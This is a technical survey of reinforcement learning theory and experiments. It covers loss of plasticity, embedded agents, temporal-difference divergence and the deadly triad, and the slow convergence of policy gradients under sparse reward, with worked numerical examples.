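Stacked linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, so extra depth doesn't expand what a linear network can represent. The benefit of depth must come from how the network changes during training. The experiment is weak evidence against nonlinear networks in general. The ones it tested had at most four layers, but looking ten steps ahead made the effective depth of the gradient calculation 40, and Lewandowski and colleagues say the resulting instability could partly explain the failure.

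### Worlds that contain their own modeller

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) reach the same limit from alignment theory in *Embedded Agency*, which examines theories of rational action that place the agent outside its world. Their example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment. Under some assumptions, AIXI does reasonably well in all of these environments, but it is uncomputable and so could not exist inside any of them.

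The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* (2018) explains why an agent within the world can't easily hold an exact model of it. The model would have to include the agent in every detail, so the agent's self-model would need to be as big as the whole agent. The agent may easily store the world's laws, but not its full state. In the Game of Life, for example, an agent could store the rule of the game but not the colour of every cell.

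A Bayesian learner in this position has a list of hypotheses that doesn't include the truth, and the usual guarantees no longer apply. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is one reply. In its simplest form, a hypothesis is a convex set $\mathcal{H}$ of environments, which means that the set also contains every mixture of its members. A hypothesis might specify the weather, for example, and leave the behaviour of other people entirely open. If the agent knew that $\mathcal{H}$ was correct, it would choose the policy with the best worst case:

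$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\in\mathcal{H}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[\text{return}]$$

The true environment then only needs to belong to one of the sets on the agent's list. For suitable lists, the agent learns to do almost as well as the worst-case value for that set. This assumption is weaker than ordinary realizability, but so is the guarantee, because a hypothesis that allows many different environments usually has a poor worst case.

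### What loss of plasticity is

To keep learning, an agent needs a network that can still learn. A network has lost plasticity when it learns new data less well than a freshly initialised network of the same design. Both networks can represent the same functions, so if only the fresh one learns the data well, the problem is optimisation rather than a lack of representational capacity. Catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new data ruins performance on old data, is a separate problem, because a network can lose plasticity without forgetting anything it has learned.

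Kumar and colleagues make the distinction exact for an agent that predicts a stream of observations. Its long-run error is the sum of two terms, forgetting and implasticity. Forgetting measures the useful information that the agent once held but lost, and implasticity measures the useful information in a new observation that it never took in. An agent with too little capacity can't avoid error, so it has to trade one term against the other.

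Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measure plasticity by taking the network at some point in training, giving it a fixed number of further steps to fit new target functions, and recording the remaining error. (The "capacity" in their title is this ability to fit new targets, not representational capacity.)

### What changes inside the network

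Some units stop responding to their inputs. For example, a rectified linear unit whose weighted sum is $x-5$ outputs zero for every input $x$ between 0 and 1. Its gradient is also zero there, so training on such inputs can't make it active again. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average absolute output divided by the average for its layer. They call a unit dormant if its score is at most a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.1$, a dormant unit's average absolute output is at most a tenth of its layer's average.

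The features in the last hidden layer can also become too similar. If that layer gives one state the features (1, 2) and another the features (2, 4), a linear output without a constant term always gives the second state twice the value of the first. Lyle and colleagues track this with the feature rank, the number of singular values of the feature matrix that exceed a small threshold. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary.

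Weights often grow as well, and an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less.

The best-supported cause of dormancy is changing targets. Sokar and colleagues trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. With fixed labels, the share of dormant units fell during training, but when they periodically shuffled the labels, the share jumped at each shuffle. A value-learning agent's bootstrapped targets also change constantly. To test whether new observations were the cause instead, the researchers trained agents on a fixed set of recorded Atari games. Dormancy still rose, and it fell only when they also fixed the targets.

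### The experiments of 2022 to 2024

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that early training can do lasting damage. They had a soft actor-critic agent collect 100 data points while controlling a simulated four-legged robot, updated its networks 100,000 times on that data, and then trained it normally. The agent still hadn't recovered after almost a million new transitions.

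They then made a more realistic agent fail by updating it nine times per step. A fresh agent given the failed agent's stored experience learned quickly and approached the best possible performance, so the failed agent had explored well enough but could not learn from what it had found. In another task, the agent reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes but learned nothing from them.

As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose reinitialising the last layers, or sometimes the whole network, at regular intervals while keeping the stored experience. They tested this on three agents and reported interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results. In Atari, a score of 1 equals a human player's, and in the control tasks the maximum is 1,000.

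| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft actor-critic, control from joint measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, control from images | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled the performance of soft actor-critic. But resets depend on stored data, and performance suffered badly when the researchers erased that data as well. An agent much smaller than its world can't store everything it has met, so resets are least suitable where the big world hypothesis applies. Performance also drops briefly after each reset, which could be unacceptable in a working robot.

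Lyle and colleagues used 1,000 images of handwritten digits to test how changing targets affects learning. They trained networks to match the outputs of a randomly initialised network, then replaced that network with a new one, and repeated this for 30 targets. Small networks fitted each new target less well than earlier ones. Networks with about a million parameters, or a thousand per image, improved from one target to the next. In agents trained on Atari games, the ability to fit new targets declined modestly during training in most games.

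To keep the features diverse, Lyle and colleagues attached ten extra outputs to the last hidden layer and penalised them for moving away from scaled-up versions of their initial values. This improved the average results of Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, across 57 Atari games. The clearest gain was in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards. With the penalty, a simpler agent that had previously scored zero there throughout training overtook standard Rainbow late in training, although it explored only by taking occasional random actions. The penalty slowed learning in some other games, but doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the slowdown.

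Sokar and colleagues' remedy, ReDo, is more selective. It gives dormant units new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. When they raised the number of updates per step from the usual 0.25 towards 2 in 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed without ReDo but improved with it.

It is less clear that dormant units cause the loss of plasticity. Sokar and colleagues found that a network with many dormant units was worse than a fresh one at learning to imitate a good agent, but the two networks also differed in everything else that training had changed. ReDo is better evidence because it acts on dormant units directly, though it also gives them new weights.

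Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues ran much longer tests in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on a sequence of tasks built from the ImageNet photograph collection, each of which involved telling two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they performed about as well as a linear network or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

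In another experiment, PPO controlled a simulated ant while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. PPO did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. Even with constant friction, it improved for only about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps, every episode ended in failure and most units had become dormant. So an agent can lose plasticity even in an environment that never changes, because its own shifting behaviour changes the data it learns from.

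Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, reinitialises a tiny fraction of little-used units at each step. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, it largely preserved the ant's performance. They conclude that sustained learning needs a continual source of randomness, but in their own image experiment the penalty, which adds no randomness, was enough to keep the network improving over at least 5,000 tasks.

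### Remedies and larger networks since 2025

Newer remedies act on the mathematical properties of the layers, including two that Alex Lewandowski and others presented in 2025. Spectral regularisation keeps the largest singular value of each layer close to one, which limits how strongly the layer can stretch its input. Deep Fourier features pass each unit's input through both a sine and a cosine. Wherever one curve bends, the other is nearly straight, so the network keeps some of the trainability of a linear network.

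Controlling weight growth also appears to make larger networks more useful. For years, agents trained from scratch used networks of two to five layers, because larger ones often brought no benefit or made training unstable. SimbaV2, an architecture that Hojoon Lee and colleagues published in 2025, holds the weights and features at a constant length and keeps the scale of the rewards steady. Soft actor-critic with SimbaV2 improved as the network grew, and set new records on a collection of 57 control tasks. This agent still learns from bootstrapped targets, so targets that change during training don't by themselves prevent large networks from being useful.

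Kevin Wang and colleagues went much further in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025). Their simulated robots had to learn to reach whatever goal they were given, without rewards or demonstrations. The value network learned by classification, picking from a batch of states the one that the robot had later reached. Networks of up to 1,024 layers performed between 2 and 50 times as well as the shallow version, depending on the task. The training targets don't include the network's own estimates, but they still shift as the robot's behaviour changes.

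These results support the view that poor trainability held back the earlier large networks. They don't settle the big world argument, because the agents trained for a limited time on simulated tasks that large networks can learn to do well.

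## Learning values from one's own estimates

A value-learning agent's targets change during training partly because the agent computes them from its own estimates. This can gradually reduce the network's plasticity. Worse, in some cases it makes the estimates grow without limit, even though the agent has plenty of data and could represent the correct values exactly.

### Why temporal-difference learning is not gradient descent

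Temporal-difference (TD) learning is the general name for methods that learn values from experience by bootstrapping, such as Q-learning. The simplest version learns the value function of a fixed policy. After a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it changes the parameters $w$ of its estimate $v_w$ by

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,\big[r+\gamma v_w(s')-v_w(s)\big]\,\nabla_w v_w(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is the TD error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. If the target were a fixed number, this would be ordinary gradient descent on half the squared error. But the target also contains $w$, so each step towards it moves it as well. The formula leaves out the gradient of $v_w(s')$, which is why researchers call this a semi-gradient method.

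TD learning isn't gradient descent on any loss. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, where the episode ends, and a table holds a value estimate for each state. The update to entry 1 depends on entry 2, but the update to entry 2 doesn't depend on entry 1. If both updates came from the gradient of a single loss, these two dependences would be equal, because the order of differentiation doesn't affect a second derivative. So the usual argument that gradient descent converges, which relies on every small step reducing the loss, doesn't apply. Tables converge instead because each Bellman update shrinks the largest error.

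Putting the missing gradient back and minimising the squared TD error is stable, but it gives wrong values when transitions are random. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, B then gives a reward of 1, C gives no reward, and there is no discount. The correct values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 0, but the squared TD error is smallest at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, because moving the values of B and C closer to that of A reduces the error on the transitions from A.

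### A divergence with a single weight

Take two states whose features are the numbers 1 and 2, so that a single weight $w$ gives them the values $w$ and $2w$. The first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. The correct weight is therefore zero. With a discount of 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, an update to the first state gives

$$w\leftarrow w+0.1\,(0.99\cdot 2w-w)=1.098\,w$$

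If $w$ starts at 10, the first state has an estimated value of 10 and a target of 19.8. The update raises $w$ to 10.98, but this also raises the target to 21.7, so the gap between the estimate and the target widens. After 100 such updates, $w$ is about 11,500 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

The growth depends on never updating the second state. Suppose that the agent stays there with probability 0.9 at each step and that otherwise the episode ends, so that it spends ten steps there on average. Updating on a step that stays multiplies $w$ by 0.996, and updating on the final step multiplies it by 0.6. Over an episode with ten steps in the second state, the total factor is

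$$1.098\times0.996^{9}\times0.6\approx0.64$$

and the weight shrinks towards zero. Updating the second state only as often as the first is not enough, because $w$ then still grows by about 5% on average per pair of updates. The updates have to match how often the agent visits each state, as van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*. They take the example from a 1997 paper by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy.

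### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data the deadly triad. The example has all three, since two states share a weight, the target contains an estimate, and the updates don't match how often the agent visits each state. Removing any one would restore stability here, but each removal has a drawback.

Without function approximation, the agent is back to a table, which is hopeless for large problems. The danger comes from interference, meaning that an update for one state changes the values of others. (Bengio (2022), in *Generalization, optimization, diverse generation*, uses interference to explain part of how bootstrapping affects generalisation.)

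An agent can avoid bootstrapping by using the complete return as its target. The target then contains no parameters, and training is true gradient descent. But the agent must wait until the episode ends, and the return includes the randomness of every later step, so learning is usually slower. The $n$-step return is a compromise that adds up $n$ actual rewards and then adds an estimate of the remaining return. With old data, though, those rewards partly reflect an old policy's actions, and reweighting them to correct for this can make the targets very noisy.

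TD learning with linear functions converges if the agent learns only from on-policy data, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997, but the agent then can't reuse old experience or learn from logs and demonstrations. Some applications require off-policy data. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) discusses economists' models of how people make choices over time, where a TD method evaluates a policy that always takes one reference action in each state. The data come from people who followed a different policy, so the method is off-policy. On-policy data doesn't guarantee convergence for neural networks, because TD learning with nonlinear functions diverges in some contrived examples even then.

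Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample shows that TD learning can diverge even on a simple problem. It has seven states, zero reward everywhere and a linear function with eight weights, which can represent any set of values for those states. The function class is therefore Bellman complete, and an agent that fitted each round of targets exactly would converge. TD learning instead takes small steps towards its targets, and its weights diverge even when exact averages replace the random samples.

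### How often values diverged on Atari

DQN combines all three elements, yet it learned to play dozens of Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of it on 57 games. They tried 336 combinations of settings, with three runs of each combination per game, for a total of more than 57,000 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. They called it soft divergence when an estimate exceeded that limit.

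No run's values grew without bound, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning, and the rate depended strongly on the settings:

| Change to plain Q-learning | Soft divergence before | Soft divergence after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1-step to 10-step returns | 94% | 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% | 67% |
| From uniform to heavily prioritised replay | 52% | 77% |

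Prioritised replay trains more often on transitions with large TD errors, so the training data reflects the agent's own visits less closely. The first and last rows therefore match the theory. The middle row contradicted the researchers' hypothesis that larger networks would behave more like lookup tables. Too little representational capacity evidently did not cause the inflated values, and the larger networks scored better despite them.

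Estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The values in the two-state example likewise explode and then return to zero if training can also change the features, by learning a number $u$ that it adds to both.

These percentages are averages over a grid that includes some deliberately extreme settings, and each run lasted only 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length for DQN. They are better evidence of which settings cause soft divergence than of how often it occurred in well-tuned agents of the time. Agents with soft divergence usually played poorly, but some with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because they still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

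### Overestimation

Q-learning also has a fault that doesn't depend on the triad. The maximum in its target tends to be too high when the estimates are noisy. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. With ten actions it averages almost 1.

Bootstrapping passes this excess back to earlier states. If every state had two such actions and the errors never averaged out, the excess would build up to nearly 50 at a discount factor of 0.99. More data gradually removes the noise from a table of values, but may never remove it from a network whose targets keep changing.

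Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010, uses one set of estimates to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen action's estimate in the example averages 0, the correct value. DQN's version gets its two sets of estimates from the current network and an older copy of it. Their errors are related, so this reduces the overestimation but doesn't eliminate it.

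Using an older copy of the network also steadies the targets, which makes it hard to tell why double Q-learning helps. Van Hasselt and colleagues separated the effects with an inverse version, in which the old copy only chooses the action and the current network evaluates it. Soft divergence fell from 61% to 33%, so reducing overestimation helped by itself. The ordinary version, which also steadies the targets, had a rate of about 10%. Overestimation can't be the only cause of divergence, however, because the two-state example has no maximum.

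### Holding the target still

DQN's remedy is a target network, a copy of the Q-network that computes the targets and is updated only occasionally. Between updates, training is ordinary regression towards fixed targets.

In the two-state example, a copy with weight $w^-$ gives the first state a target of $1.98\,w^-$. After 100 training steps the weight has almost reached that target, and the agent updates the copy to match. The weight has therefore grown about 1.98-fold in 100 updates, instead of 11,500-fold. It still diverges, but far more slowly, which gives an agent that also trains on other transitions more time to correct the error.

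Guaranteeing convergence takes more than this. In *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved convergence for several off-policy methods with linear functions, including a form of Q-learning, by keeping the weights within bounds and adding a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards zero. In the two-state example, a strong enough penalty stops the weight from growing and adds no error, because the correct weight is zero. In other cases, the penalty makes the method converge to the solution of a slightly different problem, so the final estimates are somewhat wrong.

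### Following a true gradient

Gradient TD methods, which Richard Sutton and others began to develop in 2008, replace the semi-gradient with the gradient of a genuine loss. The loss should be the square of the average TD error in each state, $\bar\delta(s)^2$. Squaring single samples would bring back the problem with states A, B and C. The modern form of these methods avoids this with the identity

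$$\bar\delta^2=\max_h\,\big(2\bar\delta h-h^2\big)$$

whose maximum is at $h=\bar\delta$. The TD error appears here without a square, so single samples give the right average. A second function learns $h(s)$, an estimate of the average TD error in each state, and the value estimate then follows

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,h(s)\,\big[\nabla_w v_w(s)-\gamma\nabla_w v_w(s')\big]$$

At the correct values for A, B and C, the average TD error is zero in every state, so the updates do not, on average, move the values of B and C closer together. In the two-state example, $h$ equals $0.98w$ once it is accurate, and each update then multiplies the weight $w$ by 0.904.

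These methods converge with linear functions, even on off-policy data. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the proof to a version that spreads credit over many steps. The guarantees are weaker for neural networks, and the variant that works best in experiments still has no proof of convergence.

Until recently, hardly anyone used gradient TD in deep reinforcement learning, partly because the versions for neural networks looked only one step ahead and learned slowly. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) derived multi-step versions. PPO with one of these as its critic did clearly better than ordinary PPO on two simulated robots and about as well on two others. Some of the gain may have come from tuning, since they tuned the new agent on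 these tasks but ran ordinary PPO with its usual settings. PPO also trains on fresh data, so this hardly tested off-policy stability. Another agent learned from each transition once and then discarded it. It beat StreamQ, a recent method for the same setting, in all five games of MinAtar, a miniature version of Atari.

### Keeping the features the same size

The two-state example diverges because the next state has a larger feature than the current one. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, turn this observation into a general condition. Choose any direction in parameter space, and let $b$ be how strongly a small move in that direction changes the current estimate, and $a$ how strongly it changes the next one. For linear functions, TD learning is stable if

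$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma ab-b^2\big]<0$$

for every direction. In the example, $a=2$ and $b=1$, so the left side is 0.98. If both features had size 1, it would be −0.01 and the weight would slowly shrink. On-policy data always satisfies the condition, because the next states then have the same distribution as the current ones.

Neural networks add a second term, which depends on the curvature of the function and can also cause divergence. Gallici and colleagues show that this term vanishes as the network gets wider. They control $a$ with LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a layer's outputs so that their overall size is the same for every input. For any $b$, $\gamma ab-b^2$ is at most $(\gamma a/2)^2$. If $a$ is at most 1, the instability is therefore at most about 0.245 for any data, and a mild penalty on the last layer's weights cancels it.

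They prove that TD learning with LayerNorm and this penalty converges without a target network or stored data if the network is wide enough. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and a fixed source of data, which a learning agent doesn't have. Training may also converge to values that aren't close to the true ones.

In Baird's counterexample, LayerNorm provided most of the stability and the penalty added a little. Gallici and colleagues then built PQN, a Q-learning agent that drops the target network and the large replay buffer and collects data from many copies of the game at once. It matched Rainbow's median Atari score about 50 times faster, though it needed somewhat more frames. In Craftax, a long survival game, PQN scored 16% of the maximum, against 15.3% for PPO.

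PQN also trains on recent data and uses multi-step returns, which weakens two parts of the triad. In Atari tests, both removing LayerNorm and going back to one-step targets hurt performance. PQN's success is therefore only partial evidence for the theorem.

### Predicting a category instead of a number

With squared error, an error of 1,000 produces a gradient a thousand times as large as an error of 1. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) replaced this loss with cross-entropy, which image classifiers use. The network divides the range of possible values into bins, predicts a probability for each, and uses the probability-weighted average of the bins as its estimate. It is trained to match a bell curve centred on the usual TD target and spread over about six bins. The gradient for each bin's logit is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities, so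 its size can never exceed 1.

This also restricts values to the chosen range. That restriction didn't produce the gain, which disappeared when Farebrother and colleagues kept the bins but went back to squared error.

The classification loss improved DQN across 60 Atari games and raised the peak success rate of a simulated robot arm by 67%. In a test with 63 variants of the game Asteroids, performance with squared error fell sharply as the network grew towards 44 million parameters, but rose slightly with the classification loss. A reported gain in chess is less relevant because the network learned from a chess engine's evaluations rather than by bootstrapping.

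The method has no convergence guarantee and still uses a target network. Its advantage over squared error on Atari vanished in deterministic versions of the games, which suggests that it mainly protects against noisy targets. This protection is useful in practice, but it does not remove the feedback in the two-state example.

### Solved, contained or avoided?

Engineers have largely contained the problem and sometimes avoid it, but nobody has solved it in general. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood and potentially unstable even with linear functions. It analyses a stable variant that uses a target network and limits the size of the estimates, but the guarantee for this variant holds only up to an error that depends on the function class.

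Other recent theory gives conditions under which the unmodified methods converge. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) covers environments where the sequence of states is statistically the same forwards and backwards, as when an agent wanders at random along a corridor. The result also requires the discount factor to meet a condition.

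Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, build on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn without changing the algorithm. They assume only that the agent chooses its actions by a smooth rule that favours high estimates, with a little random exploration. The weights then settle into a bounded region at a known rate. This helps to explain why Q-learning rarely diverges when agents gather their own data, since they mostly follow the policy they are learning about. But bounded values may still be useless, since even the Atari agents' estimates of more than a million were bounded.

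In long tasks, errors in value estimates can accumulate even when learning does not diverge. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared one-step and $n$-step targets for DQN on fixed data sets. With one-step targets, errors accumulated over the horizon, and none of the hyperparameter settings the researchers tried fixed this. They suspect that this accumulation is one of the basic reasons why value learning benefits less from scale than next-token prediction does. Their remedy is to bootstrap fewer times. An agent can also learn a model of the environment and train its values on simulated on-policy data, an approach that *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) discusses.

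*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the horizon is shortened by learning only from segments of fixed length, an agent may be unable to tell an optimal policy from a worse one, even with unlimited data. If an early choice leads to reward only after the segment has ended, the segment contains no evidence that the choice was right.

Stable values don't guarantee a good policy either. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, found that the best experience DQN and PPO agents generated during training was two to three times better than the average performance of the policies they learned. Some of that gap must be luck, because even a perfect policy's best episode beats its average in a random environment. But in a deterministic environment, the agent could have matched its best episode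 by repeating the same actions.

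## Learning a policy when reward is rare and results vary

A policy gradient agent that trains on complete returns has no bootstrapped targets, so errors can't feed back through its value estimates. But it learns from differences between returns, so it learns little at first in the many tasks where almost every early episode earns a return of zero.

### Why rare reward makes the landscape flat

In *Expressivity, Trainability, and Generalization in Machine Learning*, Jang argues that this makes reinforcement learning intractable even as a pure optimisation problem, before anyone asks whether the result generalises. The example is a babysitter who gets paid only when the parents come home. The argument has five steps:

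1. The reward comes only at the end of the episode.
2. The number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the length of the episode.
3. Only a few of these sequences succeed.
4. A policy gradient estimated from failures alone is zero.
5. Most policies produce nothing but failures in any affordable batch, so the landscape (the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters) is flat almost everywhere.

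Jang compares this landscape to Swiss cheese, with good policies in a few small holes and useless plateaus everywhere else. In supervised learning, a randomly drawn training example has at least a one in $N$ chance of being useful, where $N$ is the size of the data set.

In the earlier tree of 20 left-or-right choices, with a reward of 1 on a single branch, random choices succeed once in $2^{20}$ episodes, or about once in a million. A batch of 1,000 episodes has roughly a one in a thousand chance of containing a success. If it contains none, every return is zero and the policy doesn't change. Giving the agent a reward of −1 for each failure doesn't help, because the resulting updates point in random directions and almost cancel on average.

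Suppose the policy has one parameter $\theta_h$ for each choice along the rewarded branch, and let $p_h$ be the probability of choosing correctly there. The exact gradient is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta_h}=(1-p_h)\prod_{k=1}^{20}p_k=\frac12\cdot\frac1{2^{20}}\approx 0.0000005$$

The plateau therefore has a tiny slope and ends abruptly, and nearly all the waiting comes before the first reward. If the agent updates after each episode with a step size of 1, its first success raises each $p_h$ from 0.5 to 0.62 and the chance of another success from one in a million to one in 13,000. A second success raises that chance to about one in 1,000.

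The argument depends mostly on its third step. If only one of the 20 choices mattered, there would still be a million sequences, but half of them would succeed. Jang also reports that trying random policies was a surprisingly strong baseline, and takes this as evidence that real landscapes look like Swiss cheese. But the result is at least partly evidence against that, because random search can do well only where good policies are fairly common.

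### The same odds with a different difficulty

Suppose instead that the 20 choices lie along a corridor, and any wrong choice sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random still reaches the end only once in about a million attempts. But an agent that recognises each place and remembers what happened there fails at most 20 times, since each failure reveals the right choice at one more place. Memory hardly helps in the tree, because a wrong turn has no visible effect until the end, so even an agent that never repeats a path needs about half a million episodes on average.

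*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that methods that rely on the size of the gradient fail on a chain of this kind. Each state has four actions, one of which leads towards the reward. In a chain of about 600 states, if the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$ even though the return is at least 75 below the best possible. In longer chains, many higher derivatives are just as small, so curvature information doesn't help either. But algorithms designed for exploration, such as E³ and R-MAX, need only polynomially many samples to solve the same chain.

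The most common way to explore is to add random variation to the agent's choices, which researchers call dithering. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) explains why this can be so inefficient. An action may be worth taking even if it brings no reward and no immediate information, because it leads somewhere the agent can learn something later. Planning for such opportunities is called deep exploration, and the agent needs it in the corridor.

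### Exploration, noise and slow optimisation

An agent whose returns stay at zero may be suffering from any of three problems, which Jang's argument runs together.

Exploration has failed when the agent's data contain no good behaviour to learn from. In the tree, this is the case for roughly the first million episodes.

Gradient estimates are noisy when good episodes are rare. If one episode in 1,000 succeeds, a batch of 1,000 contains one success on average, but 37% of batches contain none and 8% contain three or more. Larger batches make the estimates less noisy.

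Optimisation can also be slow even when the gradients are exact. At a step size of 1, an agent in the tree would still need about 240,000 updates.

*Curious Explorer* (2021) shows how these problems can combine. It tested two policy gradient methods on tasks of different depths, with and without a procedure that improves exploration. At depth 5, the procedure made no apparent difference. At depth 20, the procedure greatly improved TRPO, a method that limits how far each update can change the policy. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, obtained no reward at that depth with or without the procedure.

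For small environments, theorists can separately measure how hard it is to reach every state and how hard it is to estimate the best policy from the data gathered. *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL* (Conserva, Sasso and Rauber, 2025) tested whether such measures carry over to agents with neural networks. On their own, the measures predicted DQN's performance poorly, because the same environment could pose very different challenges depending on whether the agent received a compact description of the state or an image.

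### When exact policy gradients converge, and how slowly

Policies for discrete actions usually end in a softmax, which turns one number per action, the logit $\theta(a)$, into a probability:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\theta(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\theta(b)}}$$

In a task with a single state, the exact gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta(a)}=\pi(a)\,\big(r(a)-\bar r\big)$$

where $r(a)$ is the action's expected reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The difference $r(a)-\bar r$ is the action's advantage. Because the gradient also contains $\pi(a)$, an action that the policy has almost abandoned recovers slowly, however good it is.

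*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proved that policy gradient ascent eventually finds an optimal policy if the agent has a separate logit for each state and action, exact gradients, small enough steps, and some chance of starting in every state. The proof gives no convergence rate, and the paper conjectures that convergence can be exponentially slow.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, supplied a rate. For a single state and a step size of 0.4, the shortfall after $t$ updates is at most

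$$\frac{5}{c^2\,t}$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If training starts with three equally likely actions, $c$ is at least 1/3, and 4,500 updates are enough to bring the shortfall down to 0.01. If $c$ falls to 0.001, the same guarantee takes 500 million updates.

Mei and colleagues showed this dependence on the start by running the method on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the initial probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the agent first moved towards the action worth 0.9 and needed more than 7,000 updates to get away from it. The gradients were exact, so neither exploration nor noise can explain the delay.

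The cause is that the policy can get stuck favouring the second-best action, partly because of the worst one. Suppose the policy gives the best, second-best and worst actions probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The worst action pulls the average reward down to 0.893, so the second-best action, worth 0.9, is still better than average. Its logit rises at a rate of 0.98 × 0.007, or about 0.007, while the best action's logit rises at only 0.01 × 0.107, or about 0.001.

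With many states, the delays can compound. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed an environment with at most three actions per state. Training starts from every state equally often, all actions are equally likely at first, and the gradients are exact. The number of updates needed to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07 is nevertheless at least

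$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal S|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The environment is a chain in which the right action in one state depends on what the agent does in earlier ones. Until those earlier states have converged, the gradient favours the wrong action, and the right one becomes ever less probable. Each state takes roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places before it. If the first takes 1,000 updates, the third takes about 32,000, the fifth 5.6 million and the seventh 13 billion.

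These results apply to the plain gradient. The natural policy gradient, which underlies TRPO and PPO, rescales each update to account for how strongly the parameters affect the policy. In the single-state case, this removes the factor $\pi(a)$, so each logit changes in proportion to its advantage alone. From the bad start in the three-action example, about 155 updates of the same step size would make the best action 99 times as probable as the second best. With a table of logits and exact advantages, the number of updates needed doesn't depend on the number of states. Li and colleagues suggest this helps explain why PPO and TRPO work better in practice.

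Another remedy adds a bonus to the return for the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. Many researchers describe this as a way to encourage exploration. Mei and colleagues proved that it also speeds up convergence with exact gradients, when exploration isn't needed. However, the bonus changes which policy is optimal. With a bonus weight of 0.1 in the three-action example, the optimal policy picks the second-best action 27% of the time.

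In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, Mei and Osband (2026) change the update but not the objective. They weight each action's contribution by a factor that depends on its advantage multiplied by its surprisal, $-\log\pi(a)$, so that rare bad actions contribute very little. In the limiting version, actions with negative advantages contribute nothing. At action probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01, this version raises the best action's logit by about 0.001 per unit of step size and lowers the second-best action's by about the same amount.

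Mei and Osband prove that the limiting version of their method converges to an optimal policy when each state has its own logits. They describe its escape time as logarithmic, and their bound is logarithmic in the ratio between the dominant action's probability and the best action's. But the bound is also divided by the total probability of all the non-dominant actions, so a policy that is ten times closer to certainty can take more than ten times as long to escape. They also give an example in which the method can settle on a suboptimal policy when states share parameters, as in a neural network. Still, when a network had to classify handwritten digits from rewards alone, the method recovered from bad starts faster than the plain gradient.

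### Berseth's test of what agents do with good experience

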